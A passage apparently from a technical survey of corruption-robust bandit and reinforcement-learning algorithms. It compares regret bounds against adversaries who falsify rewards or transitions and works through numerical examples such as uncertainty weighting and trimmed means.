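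Even when the rewards are real, a fixed benchmark can be too lenient if the adversary reacts to the learner. Suppose the adversary permanently reduces the 20 to 2 the first time the learner goes left. From then on, "always left" is the best policy, and a learner that follows it has no further regret, even though it would have kept earning 22 per episode if it had never gone left. The definition of regret in He's paper explicitly leaves out this loss, because it evaluates every policy on the rewards that occurred, not on those that would have occurred if the learner had followed that policy.

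A weaker benchmark can make learning feasible again. Tian and colleagues compare the learner with the minimax value, the most that a policy can guarantee against any opponent. Their algorithm has regret of order H²(SA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for large T, even though it never sees the opponent's moves. In the two-room lock, an opponent could choose a new secret sequence at random in every episode, so no policy can guarantee a success rate above about one in a million. The minimax value is therefore close to what a learner earns by guessing, so a learner that never finds the sequence still has almost no regret.

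Liu and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the minimax benchmark with an opponent who plays rock in the first half of 10,000 rock-paper-scissors games and paper in the second half. Always playing paper wins 5,000 games and draws the rest. Choosing at random wins only as often as it loses on average, yet this is enough to achieve the minimax value.

Dynamic regret is a stronger benchmark that compares the learner with a separate best policy for each episode. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* uses it, arguing that no single policy is a reasonable standard when costs and dynamics drift. But if the changes are unlimited, no learner can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret, even with one state and two actions. Suppose a coin flip before each episode decides which action earns 1 and which earns 0. The best choice always earns 1 and every learner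 averages one half, so the expected dynamic regret over T episodes is T/2. Sublinear bounds therefore require a limit on how often or how much the environment changes.

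## Regret guarantees for learners in small environments

When an attacker has a corruption budget C, no learner can avoid regret of order √T + C. If the states and actions fit in a table, some learners match this bound without knowing C. Standard exploration methods can't, because a few early corruptions are enough to make them fail.

### How early lies defeat standard learners

Suppose a learner presses one of two buttons at each of T = 1,000,000 steps. The good button always earns 1 and the bad one 0.5. An optimistic learner adds a margin of √(ln T / n) to each button's average reward, where n is the number of times it has pressed that button, and presses the button with the higher sum. An attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner presses the good button. After at most 55 false reports, the learner never presses that button again, and it loses about 500,000 in reward. In a run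 of a billion steps, 83 false reports would be enough, because the number needed grows only logarithmically with T.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) illustrates this weakness with a bot that runs searches to trigger an ad but never clicks on it, so that the advertising system shows a competitor's ad instead.

Action elimination has the same problem. The learner presses the buttons in turn and permanently drops one when their averages differ by more than the two margins combined. With true rewards, it drops the bad button after 222 presses of each and loses only 111. With 222 false rewards, it drops the good button instead.

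If the learner knows C, it can widen each margin by C/n, the most the attacker can shift an average of n rewards. It then has only a small chance of dropping the good button. For C = 250, the learner loses about 1,100 in the worst case. But it loses about 800 even when nobody attacks, because the wider margins delay its decision. It has no guarantee if the true C exceeds 250.

### Learners at different speeds

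Lykouris and colleagues (2018) run a fast copy and a slow copy of the eliminating learner. At each step, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C, where C is the total corruption, and the fast copy otherwise. The attacker has to choose how to corrupt the reward before this random draw, so on average only about one unit of corruption reaches the slow copy. When the slow copy eliminates an action, the fast copy must eliminate it too.

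With C = 250, the attacker can still make the fast copy drop the good button. The slow copy needs about 640 turns to identify the bad button as worse, which takes about 160,000 steps because it acts only once every 250 steps. Meanwhile, the fast copy keeps pressing the bad button, for a total loss of about 80,000. That is far less than 500,000 but far more than the 1,100 lost by the learner with wider margins. When nobody attacks, however, the two copies together lose only about 270.

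When C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies, or 20 for a million steps. At each step it picks copy ℓ with probability of about 2^(−ℓ), and when a copy eliminates an action, all lower-numbered copies, which run more often, eliminate it too. For C = 250, copy 8 acts about once in 256 steps on average and corrects the copies below it, although the learner does not identify copy 8 as the one that matters. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is of order AC/g for each inferior action, where g is its gap to the best action, plus the usual regret without corruption.

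In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) removed the division by the gap. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an action permanently. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last, and estimates the gaps using only data from the previous epoch. It then tries each action a number of times proportional to 1/(estimated gap)², in random order.

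If the attacker adds total corruption C in an epoch of N steps, each estimate shifts by at most about 2C/N. In the next epoch, of about 4N steps, the learner may prefer an action that is about that much worse than it appears. This adds a loss of about 4N × 2C/N = 8C, regardless of N. With each further epoch, the remaining estimation error shrinks eightfold while the epoch length grows fourfold, so the added loss halves. Summing over the A actions gives a total regret equal to the usual regret without corruption plus a term of order AC.

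Over a million steps with ten actions, BARBAR can therefore withstand a budget of about 316 with its worst-case regret growing by at most a constant factor. That figure omits large constants. With the proof's constants and a 1% chance of failure, the first epoch in the two-button example lasts about 21,000 steps, and the learner loses about 72,000 over the run even if nobody attacks.

BARBAR actually incurs the factor A in the corruption term, and Gupta and colleagues asked whether another algorithm could avoid it. BARBAR's epoch lengths depend on the rewards it observes, so an attacker can manipulate those lengths to make the learner choose bad actions more often. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) addresses this question with a variant called BARBAT, which sets the epoch lengths without using the rewards and gives the leftover steps to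 the action that did best in the previous epoch.

### Why elimination fails with many states

With several states, elimination can fail badly even without an attacker. Lykouris and colleagues prove this in their 2019 paper using a lock environment with fixed dynamics. In each of H states in a row, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end. Only the correct action in the last state earns a reward.

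An eliminating learner picks at random among the actions it has not yet ruled out. Until it opens the lock, its data are the same as in an environment with no rewards, where every action is equally good, so it has no reason to rule any out and must find the whole combination by chance. With two actions and 20 steps, its expected regret throughout the first 262,144 episodes is at least one eighth of the number of episodes played so far.

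An optimistic learner opens this lock quickly because it deliberately returns to the furthest state it has reached and tries an untested action there. False early feedback can still mislead it, so a robust learner has to explore optimistically without assuming that its early data is accurate.

If the learner knows an upper limit on C, wider margins work here too. Lykouris and colleagues widen the margin for each state and action by a term proportional to this limit divided by the number of visits. Assuming a limit of √(HT/(SA)) adds no more than the usual worst-case regret, up to factors of H. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, this simple learner can withstand about 500 corrupted episodes in a million. It has no guarantee beyond that, and it can't exploit an environment where good actions are clearly better than the rest.

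### Supervising the optimistic learners

The main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues extends the 20 bandit copies to many states. Each copy estimates the highest and lowest plausible Q-value of every action, using both its own share of the episodes and the full record. Copies meant to tolerate more corruption widen the margins on the full record more.

Before each episode, the most tolerant copy rules out every action whose highest plausible value is below another action's lowest plausible value. It passes the remaining actions to the next copy, which repeats the process, down to the least tolerant copy. Each copy then explores optimistically among the actions it received. The eliminations apply only to that episode, so a copy can reverse them when it has better data.

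This supervision fails if the copies visit different states. In the three-square example, a misled copy might go right from square 1 and then make a bad choice in square 2. A tolerant copy that always goes left has no data on square 2, so it can't correct that choice. The algorithm therefore switches copies in the middle of episodes. It starts with the least tolerant copy, and at every step a more tolerant one has a small chance of taking over. This lets the tolerant copies collect data in the states where the others go wrong.

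Up to factors of S, A, H and logarithms, the regret is of order (1 + C)√T + C². If the gaps between actions are large, a second bound replaces √T with a quantity that grows only like log T. In the worst case, however, the simple learner with wider margins has a better bound for every C it can withstand, so the added complexity helps mainly when the gaps are large.

### Treating whole policies as actions

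*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) gives a regret bound that does not multiply C by √T. Its approach applies the method of Gupta and colleagues to policies instead of actions, and estimates the gap between each policy and the best one.

There are too many policies to test each one separately, so the learner reuses its data. To evaluate the policy "always go right", it takes a stored result of going right from square 1, then one of going right from the square where that move ended, and so on. Across all simulations of one policy, it uses each stored result at most once. If too many simulated episodes run out of stored results, the learner plays the policy for real and adds the new data to the store. The number of policies it has to play grows as SA, up to logarithmic factors, rather than with the total number of policies.

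This procedure also reveals some attacks. If it takes more episodes than it could require under the true dynamics, the attacker must have falsified the transitions by at least a certain amount. The learner then discards the data from that attempt and restarts the epoch.

The regret is of order √T + C². The squared term arises when an attacker corrupts one epoch without triggering the test and then forces the learner to restart the next epoch many times. During the restarts, the learner relies on the corrupted estimates from the previous epoch. This attack requires falsified transitions, so an attacker who changes only rewards adds only a term of order C.

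The algorithm still has to simulate every policy, which makes it impractical.

### Balancing regret across guesses

Wei and colleagues obtain √T + C regret with a computationally efficient algorithm. It runs copies of a learner designed for a known C, such as the one with wider margins, each with a different guess at C.

For a million episodes, the guesses are roughly 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on. Lower guesses aren't necessary, because the learner has regret of order √T, or 1,000, even without an attack. The copy with the lowest guess acts in about half of the episodes, the next in a quarter and the next in an eighth. A copy whose guess is right therefore encounters at most about 512 units of corruption on average, whatever the guess.

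The learner then checks whether the less tolerant copies earn enough reward. Suppose that, over 100,000 episodes, the copy with a guess of 1,024 runs in half of them and earns 30,000, while the copy with a guess of 8,192 runs in a sixteenth and earns 5,000. Scaled up to all the episodes, these totals are 60,000 and 80,000. If the difference is too large to be explained by chance and the first copy's regret bound, the true C must exceed 1,024. The learner then drops that guess and restarts with 2,048 as the lowest.

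This test compares only total rewards, so the copies don't need to visit the same states. The test also limits the reward lost to a wrong guess, because until it fails, copies whose guesses are too low must be earning nearly as much as a copy whose guess is high enough.

This test introduces chance error, which is larger for copies that act rarely. For C = 16,000, the lowest sufficient guess is 16,384, and its copy acts once in 32 episodes. Scaling up its rewards gives a chance error of about √(32 × 1,000,000), or 5,700, which is less than C. If the guesses had started at 1, that copy would act about once in 33,000 episodes and the error would be about 180,000. Starting at √T makes the error roughly the geometric mean of √T and C, so the error can't change the order of the bound.

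Wei and colleagues also prove a bound of min(1/g, √T) + C, where g is the gap in expected reward between the best and second-best policies. The algorithm picks a candidate for the best policy and repeatedly tests it against a learner restricted to the other policies. The bound improves on √T + C only if there is a single best policy, which is a strong condition. In the three-square example, two policies that differ only in square 3 both earn 22, so g is zero and the bound is √T + C.

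### Comparing the three bounds

The table compares the bounds for a million episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factors that depend on S, A and H.

| Bound | Proved by | When the attacker chooses | What C counts | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | Lykouris and colleagues, 2019 to 2021 | Before each episode, knowing the probabilities with which the learner will pick a policy | Corrupted episodes | 111,000 | 2,001,000 |
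| √T + C² | Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Before the learner draws its policy | Size of the changes to rewards and transitions | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| √T + C | Wei and colleagues, 2022 | Before each episode, knowing all earlier ones | Size of the changes to rewards and transitions | 1,100 | 2,000 |

If each episode earns at most 1, regret over a million episodes cannot exceed a million. At C = 1,000, only the bound of Wei and colleagues is below that limit.

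The same attack can have a different C in each row. An attacker who changes one reward by 0.01 in each of a million episodes corrupts all of them, but the changes add up to only 10,000. If an attacker completely rewrites 100 ten-step episodes, C is 100 when it counts corrupted episodes and up to 2,000 by Wei and colleagues' measure. The larger value raises their bound from 1,100 to as much as 3,000, which is still far below 111,000.

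The omitted factors matter more. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the bound of Lykouris and colleagues has a term of 400 million for C = 1, and the √T term in the bound of Chen and colleagues is about 250 million. Both papers allow rewards of up to 10 per episode, so a learner can lose at most 10 million, and neither bound guarantees anything at this size. For C = 100, the bound of Wei and colleagues is about 11,000 times an unspecified power of H. The maximum possible loss in their case is one million, so the bound is informative only if the exponent is below about 2. The table therefore shows how the bounds grow with C and T, but it doesn't predict the regret of an actual run.

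All three bounds also assume that the attacker commits to its changes before it sees which policy the learner has drawn. Chen and colleagues give a second algorithm for attackers who see the policy and every action before making changes. Random draws don't protect the learner from these attackers, so the algorithm eliminates policies permanently but uses margins wide enough to keep the best one as long as C is below about √(HT). Its regret is of order √T + C², and against these attackers false rewards alone are enough to cause the C² term.

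No learner can guarantee regret of √T + C against such an attacker if C counts only the changes the attacker actually makes, because the attacker can hide the 20 in square 3 from a learner with √T regret with changes that total only order √T. The bound of Wei and colleagues still holds because their C also counts changes in states the learner doesn't visit.

### When changed rewards are real

*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) compares the learner with the best fixed policy in the environments the adversary created. Its regret bound is of order √T + Cₚ, where T is the number of episodes and Cₚ counts only changes to the transitions. If the rewards change completely in every episode and Cₚ is 100, √T + Cₚ is 1,100 for a million episodes. The bound of Wei and colleagues would also count the reward changes and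 could exceed a million.

Like earlier methods for handling changing rewards, the algorithm divides the loss it observes in a state by the probability of reaching that state. This can greatly overestimate the loss when an adversary changes the dynamics. Suppose the learner expects to reach a state with probability 1/400, and the loss there is 1. If the adversary sends it there in one episode, the learner records a loss of 400, and every policy that uses this state looks much worse than it is.

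The algorithm compensates by lowering the recorded costs of rarely visited states. It groups states by the probability p of reaching them: 1/512 to 1/256, 1/256 to 1/128, and so on. For each state, it subtracts a bonus of 4H/p from the recorded cost the first Cₚ/(2H) times the state falls in a given group. The bonuses add up to about 2Cₚ/p, which is enough to cover the errors the adversary can cause in that group, without the learner needing to know which episodes the adversary corrupted.

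This version requires Cₚ as an input, but Jin and colleagues also give a general method for converting an algorithm that requires the corruption level into one that doesn't, which introduces logarithmic factors. They bound only expected regret, and they assume a weaker adversary than Wei and colleagues do, one that must fix every reward and transition before the first episode.

When a learner is judged by the true rewards, the regret bound again includes the total reward corruption. Regret in the true environment differs from regret in the corrupted ones by at most the total corruption of rewards and transitions. The result of Jin and colleagues therefore also implies a bound of order √T + C in the true environment when the adversary fixes its changes in advance.

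### Corrupted constraints

A learner may also have to respect limits it doesn't know in advance, such as a cap on average spending. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for bandits. The rewards may change arbitrarily, and C counts only the changes to the constraints. The paper measures both regret and violation, which is the total amount by which the learner exceeds its limits, without subtracting the amounts by which it stays below them at other times.

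If the learner sees after each step how every action would have affected the constraints, both regret and violation are of order √T + C, even when C is unknown. Stradi and colleagues also describe a 2025 method for constrained MDPs with bounds of this order, but C in those bounds also includes changes to the rewards.

If the learner sees the effect of only the action it chose, constraint violation is still of order √T + C, but the regret bound rises to √T + C√T. The learner first explores at random for about √T steps to estimate the constraints. In a run of a million steps, this phase lasts about 1,000 steps, and an attack of size C = 100 during it can shift the estimates by about 0.1. If that makes the learner avoid the best option for the rest of the run, its regret is about 100,000.

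Exploring for longer reduces the effect of the corruption, but the exploration itself adds more regret and more violations. With T^(2/3), or 10,000, steps of exploration, the regret bound for C = 100 falls from 101,000 to 20,000, while the violation bound rises from 1,100 to 10,100. The exploration length that minimises the regret bound depends on C, which the learner doesn't know.

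## Regret guarantees when there are too many states to list

A learner that keeps a table estimates each entry separately, so its regret bound grows with S and A. With millions of states the bound is useless, and a learner that sees camera images may never encounter exactly the same state twice, so it has to generalise. It usually does this by learning one weight for each of d features, as in a linear MDP, so that d replaces S and A in the bounds.

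Generalising also helps the attacker. A false reward in a table changes one entry and whatever the learner later computes from it, but in a linear model it changes the weights, and therefore the estimates for every state with similar features. Shared features protected the learner in the dose example only because the attacker had to report the target action's rewards truthfully, whereas an attacker who only wants to cause regret can lie about any action.

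Most of the theory starts from linear contextual bandits, where each episode has one step and the available actions change from round to round, as when a website picks an article for each new visitor. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) notes that action elimination, the idea behind most earlier robust bandit algorithms, doesn't work here because the action set keeps changing and may be infinite.

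### How early lies can outweigh later evidence

Wei and colleagues show the problem using a single feature. Suppose a trading program must buy or sell each day, for a stake it doesn't choose. Buying always earns the stake and selling always loses it. The stake is 1 on the first 1,000 days and about 0.03 on every later day. During the first 1,000 days, the attacker reports every gain as a loss and vice versa.

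The feature is the stake, with a plus sign for buying and a minus sign for selling. Its true weight is 1, but the false reports fit a weight of −1. Least squares estimates the weight as

(sum of feature × reward) / (λ + sum of feature²)

where λ is a small constant. The program buys if the estimate is positive and sells if it is negative. Each false report adds −1 to the top of the fraction, while each honest report adds only about 0.03², or 0.001. The program therefore needs a million honest days to outweigh 1,000 false ones, and in a run of a million days it keeps selling until the end. It loses 2 on each of the first 1,000 days and about 0.063 on each later day, or about 65,000 in total.

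The small stake in this example is √(C/T). This value causes the most regret, because each mistake would add less regret if the stake were smaller, and the learner would recover sooner if it were larger. The regret is of order √(CT), compared with √T + C for a learner with a table. For T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, these are about 32,000 and 2,000, ignoring constants.

A table would work well here. The false reports would affect only the entries for the large stake, and the learner would find the right action for the small stake after trying each action once. It would lose only about 2,000. But if the stake were different every day, each day would need a new row and the table would never be useful.

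Wider margins protect a table-based learner that knows C, but they don't help the trading program. Buying and selling the same stake are equally uncertain, so a wider margin raises both estimates equally and doesn't change which is higher.

### Weighting observations by uncertainty

The false reports are so influential because they involve a large stake and arrive when the program has little other data. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give such observations less weight. They measure the uncertainty of an action with feature vector x as

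u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ = λI + sum of wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

and the sum runs over past observations, each with its weight w. With one feature, u is the size of the feature divided by the square root of λ plus the weighted sum of past squares. It is large for an unfamiliar action and shrinks as the learner collects data on similar ones.

In each round, the learner fits its reward weights θ by minimising

λ‖θ‖² + sum of wᵢ(θ · xᵢ − rᵢ)²

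and picks the action with the highest θ · x + βu(x), where β sets the width of the margin. After seeing the reward, it gives the new observation the weight

w = min(1, α/u(x)).

So uncertainty makes the learner more likely to try an action and less willing to rely on the result.

This works because it limits β, which must be large enough to keep the true reward within βu(x) of the estimate. Random noise requires a β of order √d, and corrupting a reward by c adds at most c × w × u. Without the weights, u can be as large as a constant, so corruption totaling C can force β up to about √d + C. The regret is at most about β times the sum of the chosen actions' uncertainties, and that sum is of order √(dT), so corruption adds a term of order C√(dT). For d = 10, C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, that term is over 3 million, which exceeds the largest possible regret of 2 million when rewards are between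 −1 and 1.

The weights keep w × u at or below α, so each corrupted observation adds at most α times the size of its corruption to β. Setting α = √d/C, where C is the total corruption, keeps the combined effect on β to at most √d, about the same as the effect of noise.

The price is that the learner makes less use of its data. In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties still add up to about √(dT). In the other rounds w × u = α, so u = wu²/α. A standard result says that the sum of wu² is only of order d, up to logarithms, so the uncertainties in these rounds add up to about d/α = C√d. Multiplying both sums by β, which is about √d, gives a regret of order

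d√T + dC.

Known lower bounds for linear bandits match both terms. For the values above, the bound is 20,000.

In the trading example, the formula of He and colleagues gives α = 0.001 if the noise scale is 1. The weights reduce the influence of a false report at the large stake from that of 1,000 honest reports at the small stake to that of at most 32, because the weight is inversely proportional to the stake. With the weights, the program recovers after about 24,000 small-stake days and loses about 3,500 instead of 65,000.

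The algorithm is also fast, because it can update its estimate with a formula that doesn't need more computation as data accumulates. An earlier method by Wei and colleagues also had a corruption term linear in C, but its bound was d^4.5 × √T + d⁴C and it was computationally inefficient.

Weighting by uncertainty limits the influence of accurate and false observations alike, without identifying which are false. Uncorrupted rewards can also be misleading if they are sometimes extreme, as in finance. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) combines similar weights with a loss that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. If the noise has finite variance, the bound is again d√T + dC. If the variance is infinite and only the 1.5th power of the noise has a finite average, the bound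 becomes d × T^(2/3) + dC × T^(1/6), which raises it from 20,000 to 200,000 in the running example.

### Attackers who act before or after the learner's choice

In He and colleagues' work, the attacker sees the learner's action and the true reward before deciding whether to corrupt that reward. C includes only the corruption the attacker actually applies, and the learner needs to know C to set α.

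If C is unknown, the learner has to guess it. If it guesses 1,000, the bound of 20,000 is guaranteed only for C up to 1,000. A guess of 10,000 covers larger attacks but raises the bound to 110,000, even when nobody attacks. He et al. prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. If a learner has regret of at most R without corruption, an attacker with a budget of order R/d can force regret proportional to T. This is because, among d unrelated actions, the learner tries at least one bad action no more than about R/d times. If that action were actually the best, the attacker could hide this by falsifying the feedback only on those occasions.

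An attacker who must commit before the learner acts is weaker. Against this attacker, running copies of the learner with different guesses of C, as in small environments, gives a regret bound of d√T + dC even when C is unknown.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, work out how much it matters whether the attacker acts before or after the learner chooses, when the set of actions is fixed. An attacker who acts after the choice is equivalent to one who plans a change to every action's reward in advance, with only the change to the chosen action counting toward total corruption. If the attacker must act first, the largest planned change counts instead, as in the measure of Wei and colleagues.

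Suppose a learner presses 100 unrelated buttons at random, 10,000 times in all, so that it presses each about 100 times. An attacker with a budget of 100 who sees each press can lower the reported reward by 1 whenever the learner presses the best button, which lowers that button's average by 1. An attacker who must commit before seeing the press uses 1 unit of its budget in every round in which it plans to lie about that button, but the learner presses the button in only about 1 of every 100 rounds. The same budget therefore lowers the average by about 0.01.

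An attacker that commits before the learner draws its action can do more damage when actions share features than when they don't, because lies about many actions can all distort the same estimate. In an epoch of m rounds, Liu and colleagues draw actions at random from a distribution that keeps the uncertainty about every action low. One lie can shift another action's estimate by up to d/m times the size of the lie, where d is the number of features, but the average shift over the learner's random draws is at most √d/m times that size. With d = 100, m = 10,000 and lies totaling C = 100, the estimate can shift by 1 if the attacker acts after the draw and by about 0.1 if it acts before.

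Their regret bound is d√T + dC against an attacker who acts second and d√T + √d × C against one who acts first, and neither can be improved except by logarithmic factors. Only a randomized learner can achieve the smaller bound, because an attacker can predict a deterministic learner's next action and plan a lie for that action alone, which makes acting first as good as acting second. The algorithm of He and colleagues is deterministic, so it can't achieve the smaller bound. Liu and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can achieve it when the set of actions changes from round to round.

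An attacker who acts after seeing the learner's choice is even more dangerous if the true rewards also change arbitrarily. Learners designed for changing rewards divide the observed reward by the probability of having chosen that action, so if the probability was 1/400, any corruption of the reward is multiplied by 400. An attacker who must commit before the learner chooses gains nothing from this on average, because the learner picks the action so rarely, but one who acts afterward can wait until the learner picks it.

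Liu and colleagues obtained regret of order √(d³T) + dC with an algorithm that probably can't run in polynomial time. Their efficient version had a bound of d³√T + d^2.5 × C, which is about 1.3 million for the running example. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, October 2026) reduced the bound to d√T + dC, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm gives each action a radius that limits how far a single corruption can shift that action's estimate, no matter which action the learner picked. The radii never shrink, so the total error in an action's estimate is at most a constant times C times its final radius. The algorithm adds a bonus proportional to the radius, which cancels this error in the analysis. Di and Gu replace infinite action sets with a fine grid, but the number of grid points is exponential in d. Whether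 an efficient algorithm can achieve the same bound is still open.

### From bandits to linear MDPs

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extends the weights to episodes with several steps. Before each episode, the learner works backwards from the last step. At each step, it adds the reward from every past observation to the current estimate for the state that followed, fits a weighted regression to these sums, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. After playing the episode, it calculates the weights of the new observations.

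A false next state makes this sum wrong, just as a false reward does, so the weights limit the effect of both. Ye and colleagues measure corruption by how much it can change the sum's expected value, and C is an upper limit on the total change at any one step of the episode. With ten steps per episode, the attacker can therefore cause a total change of up to 10C.

For linear MDPs with a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the regret is of order

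√(d³H²T) + dHC.

This is still the best known bound for corrupted linear MDPs at the end of 2026. With d = 10, H = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, the bound is about 416,000, of which 316,000 would remain without any attack. The first term is high partly because each step's estimate depends on estimates for later steps, which come from the same data. The proof therefore has to hold for every estimate the learner might have formed, which adds a factor of √d.

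Earlier bounds were much worse. Lykouris and colleagues had a corruption term of C²√T, which over a million episodes is informative only for C below about 32. Wei and colleagues had an efficient algorithm with regret of order √((1 + C)T) and an inefficient one with a bound of Hd^4.5 × √T + Hd⁴C. In the example, the first term of the second bound is 316 million, a thousand times the first term in Ye and colleagues' bound. If the attacker commits first, the copies with different guesses of C can use Ye and colleagues' learner and keep its bound even when C is unknown.

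*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which the dynamics are fixed but the rewards change. Earlier algorithms for this problem that achieved regret of order √T were computationally inefficient.

### Richer function classes

Nonlinear models have no matrix Σ from which to compute uncertainty. Ye and colleagues instead compare functions that the learner might use to predict rewards. An observation is uncertain if one of these functions nearly agrees with the current estimate on all past data but differs greatly from it on that observation. The weights then work as before.

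The regret depends on the eluder dimension of the class, which is the length of the longest sequence of points in which no point's value can be predicted, to a chosen precision, from the values of the points before it. The eluder dimension is about d for linear functions and about d² for quadratic functions. It is much larger for a class in which any one of a million states might hold a reward of 1 and all the others hold 0. Seeing 0 in half of the states does not reveal the reward of any particular state in the other half, so the eluder dimension is about a million and the learner does no better than with a table.

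If D is the eluder dimension, added up over the steps of an episode, and N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely, the regret is of order

√(HDT ln N) + DC.

Ye and colleagues call the algorithm efficient whenever the learner can solve the weighted regression efficiently. The learner can do this for linear functions, and the uncertainty then has a simple formula. For other function classes, computing the uncertainty is a separate optimisation problem, and the theorem assumes the learner has a good enough approximation to its solution.

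Wei and colleagues cover a wider set of environments, those with low Bellman-eluder dimension, but only with regret of order √((1 + C)T) and an inefficient algorithm. For contextual bandits whose contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) reduces learning to about log T ordinary regressions over the whole run. Its framework also allows corrupted rewards, and it doesn't use optimism, which can fail with general function classes.

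A learner can also model the dynamics instead of estimating Q-values. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* does this with weighted maximum likelihood and obtains regret of order √T + C, ignoring factors that depend on H and the size of the model class. The learner must know the rewards and have a class of models that includes the true one. The paper measures corruption by the relative change in a transition's probability, so raising the chance of slipping on ice from 10% to 90% for a single move counts as 8 units of corruption. The attacker also can't cause a transition that is impossible under the true dynamics, so it couldn't change anything in the three-square example, where each move has only one possible outcome.

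The table gives the best known bounds when the learner knows C. The examples use d = 10, H = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Attacker acts | Regret | Example | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit, changing set of actions | Second | d√T + dC | 20,000 | Yes |
| Linear bandit, fixed set of actions | First | d√T + √d × C | 13,000 | If the learner can list the actions |
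| Linear bandit, rewards also change | Second | d√T + dC | 20,000 | Not for general sets of actions |
| Linear MDP | Second | √(d³H²T) + dHC | 416,000 | Yes |
| MDP with eluder dimension D | Second | √(HDT ln N) + DC | Depends on the class | If regression and uncertainty are easy to compute |
| MDP with low Bellman-eluder dimension | First | √((1 + C)T), times factors for the class | Depends on the class | No |

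### When the features are wrong

Features rarely describe an environment exactly, and in these theorems model error counts as corruption. If a linear model is off by 0.001 in every round, the errors add up to C = 1,000 over a million rounds, even without an attacker. That total equals the whole corruption budget in the running example, and it keeps growing with T. The bound of He and colleagues then allows a loss of d × 0.001 per round, no matter how large T is. The best possible bound for errors of this kind has √d in place of d.

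The outlook is better if the model is accurate for good actions and less so for bad ones. Liu and colleagues assume that the error for each action is at most a fraction ρ of its gap to the best action. The total error is then at most ρ times the regret, so a learner with regret R has in effect faced corruption of at most ρR. Putting this into the bound gives

R ≤ d√T + dρR,

leaving out constants. If ρ is at most 1/(2d), it follows that R is at most 2d√T, about the same as with a perfect model. A specialised algorithm for linear bandits tolerates ρ up to about 1/√d, and beyond that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. With 100 features, the model may therefore be wrong by about a tenth of each gap instead of a hundredth. For linear MDPs, Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee only for ρ up to about 1/(dH), which is 1% with ten features and ten steps.

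## Guarantees when a fixed share of the data is false

Dishonest users, like model error, cause corruption that grows as long as the learner runs. If 1% of a chatbot's users rate its answers dishonestly, the number of false ratings grows in proportion to the number of conversations, so the corruption budget C is a fixed fraction of the number of episodes T. A regret bound of √T + C then allows a loss of 0.01 per episode indefinitely. Factors omitted from this expression make the bound weaker. In the bound of Ye and colleagues for linear MDPs, the corruption term is dHC, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps per episode. If d and H are both 10 and C = 0.01T, this term equals T, the most a learner can lose in T episodes. If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, C has no upper limit.

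Theorems for a fixed share ε of false data therefore ask how close the learner's final answer comes to the truth.

### How one report in a hundred reverses a choice

Q-learning in effect averages the rewards it receives, and one extreme value can dominate an average. Suppose an attacker in the three-square example replaces the reward of 20 in square 3 with −2,000, but only 1% of the time. The average reported reward there is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −0.2. Going right then seems to earn 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, less than the 6 for staying left.

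Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that ordinary Q-learning converges to the Q-values of an environment with these averaged rewards. For any ε > 0, the attacker can shift the Q-values by any amount by reporting large enough rewards.

The robust algorithm that Maity and Mitra presented at ICML 2026 is designed for an attacker that knows the environment and the history. A random draw at each step determines whether the attacker may replace the reward. Uncorrupted rewards are noisy, and the learner can assume only that their variance is finite, so an extreme reward is not necessarily false.

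The problem would be easy without that noise, because all honest reports for the same state and action would be identical. The median of all reports for that state and action would then be exactly right as long as fewer than half of them were false. In the example with three squares, about 99% of the reports from square 3 would be 20.

### The trimmed mean

For noisy rewards, the algorithm keeps every report it has received for each state and action and estimates their average with a trimmed mean. Suppose a reward averages 10 and the learner has 20 reports. It sorts the first ten:

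7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13

The trimmed mean takes the second-lowest and second-highest of the first ten reports, 8 and 12, as cutoffs. The other ten reports are 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and a false −1,000,000. Their ordinary average is −99,991. The trimmed mean moves any value outside the cutoffs to the nearer cutoff, so the false report counts as 8 and the average is 98/10 = 9.8. A false report of −1,000,000,000 would give the same answer. If the false report had been among the first ten, it would have been the lowest, and the lower cutoff would still have been a genuine value.

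The example trims one report in ten at each end, whereas the algorithm trims a share of 12ε at each end, plus an allowance for chance that shrinks as reports accumulate. With these settings, the two cutoffs meet once ε reaches about 4%, although the theorem is stated for any ε below one half. The learner also has to know ε, or at least an upper limit on it.

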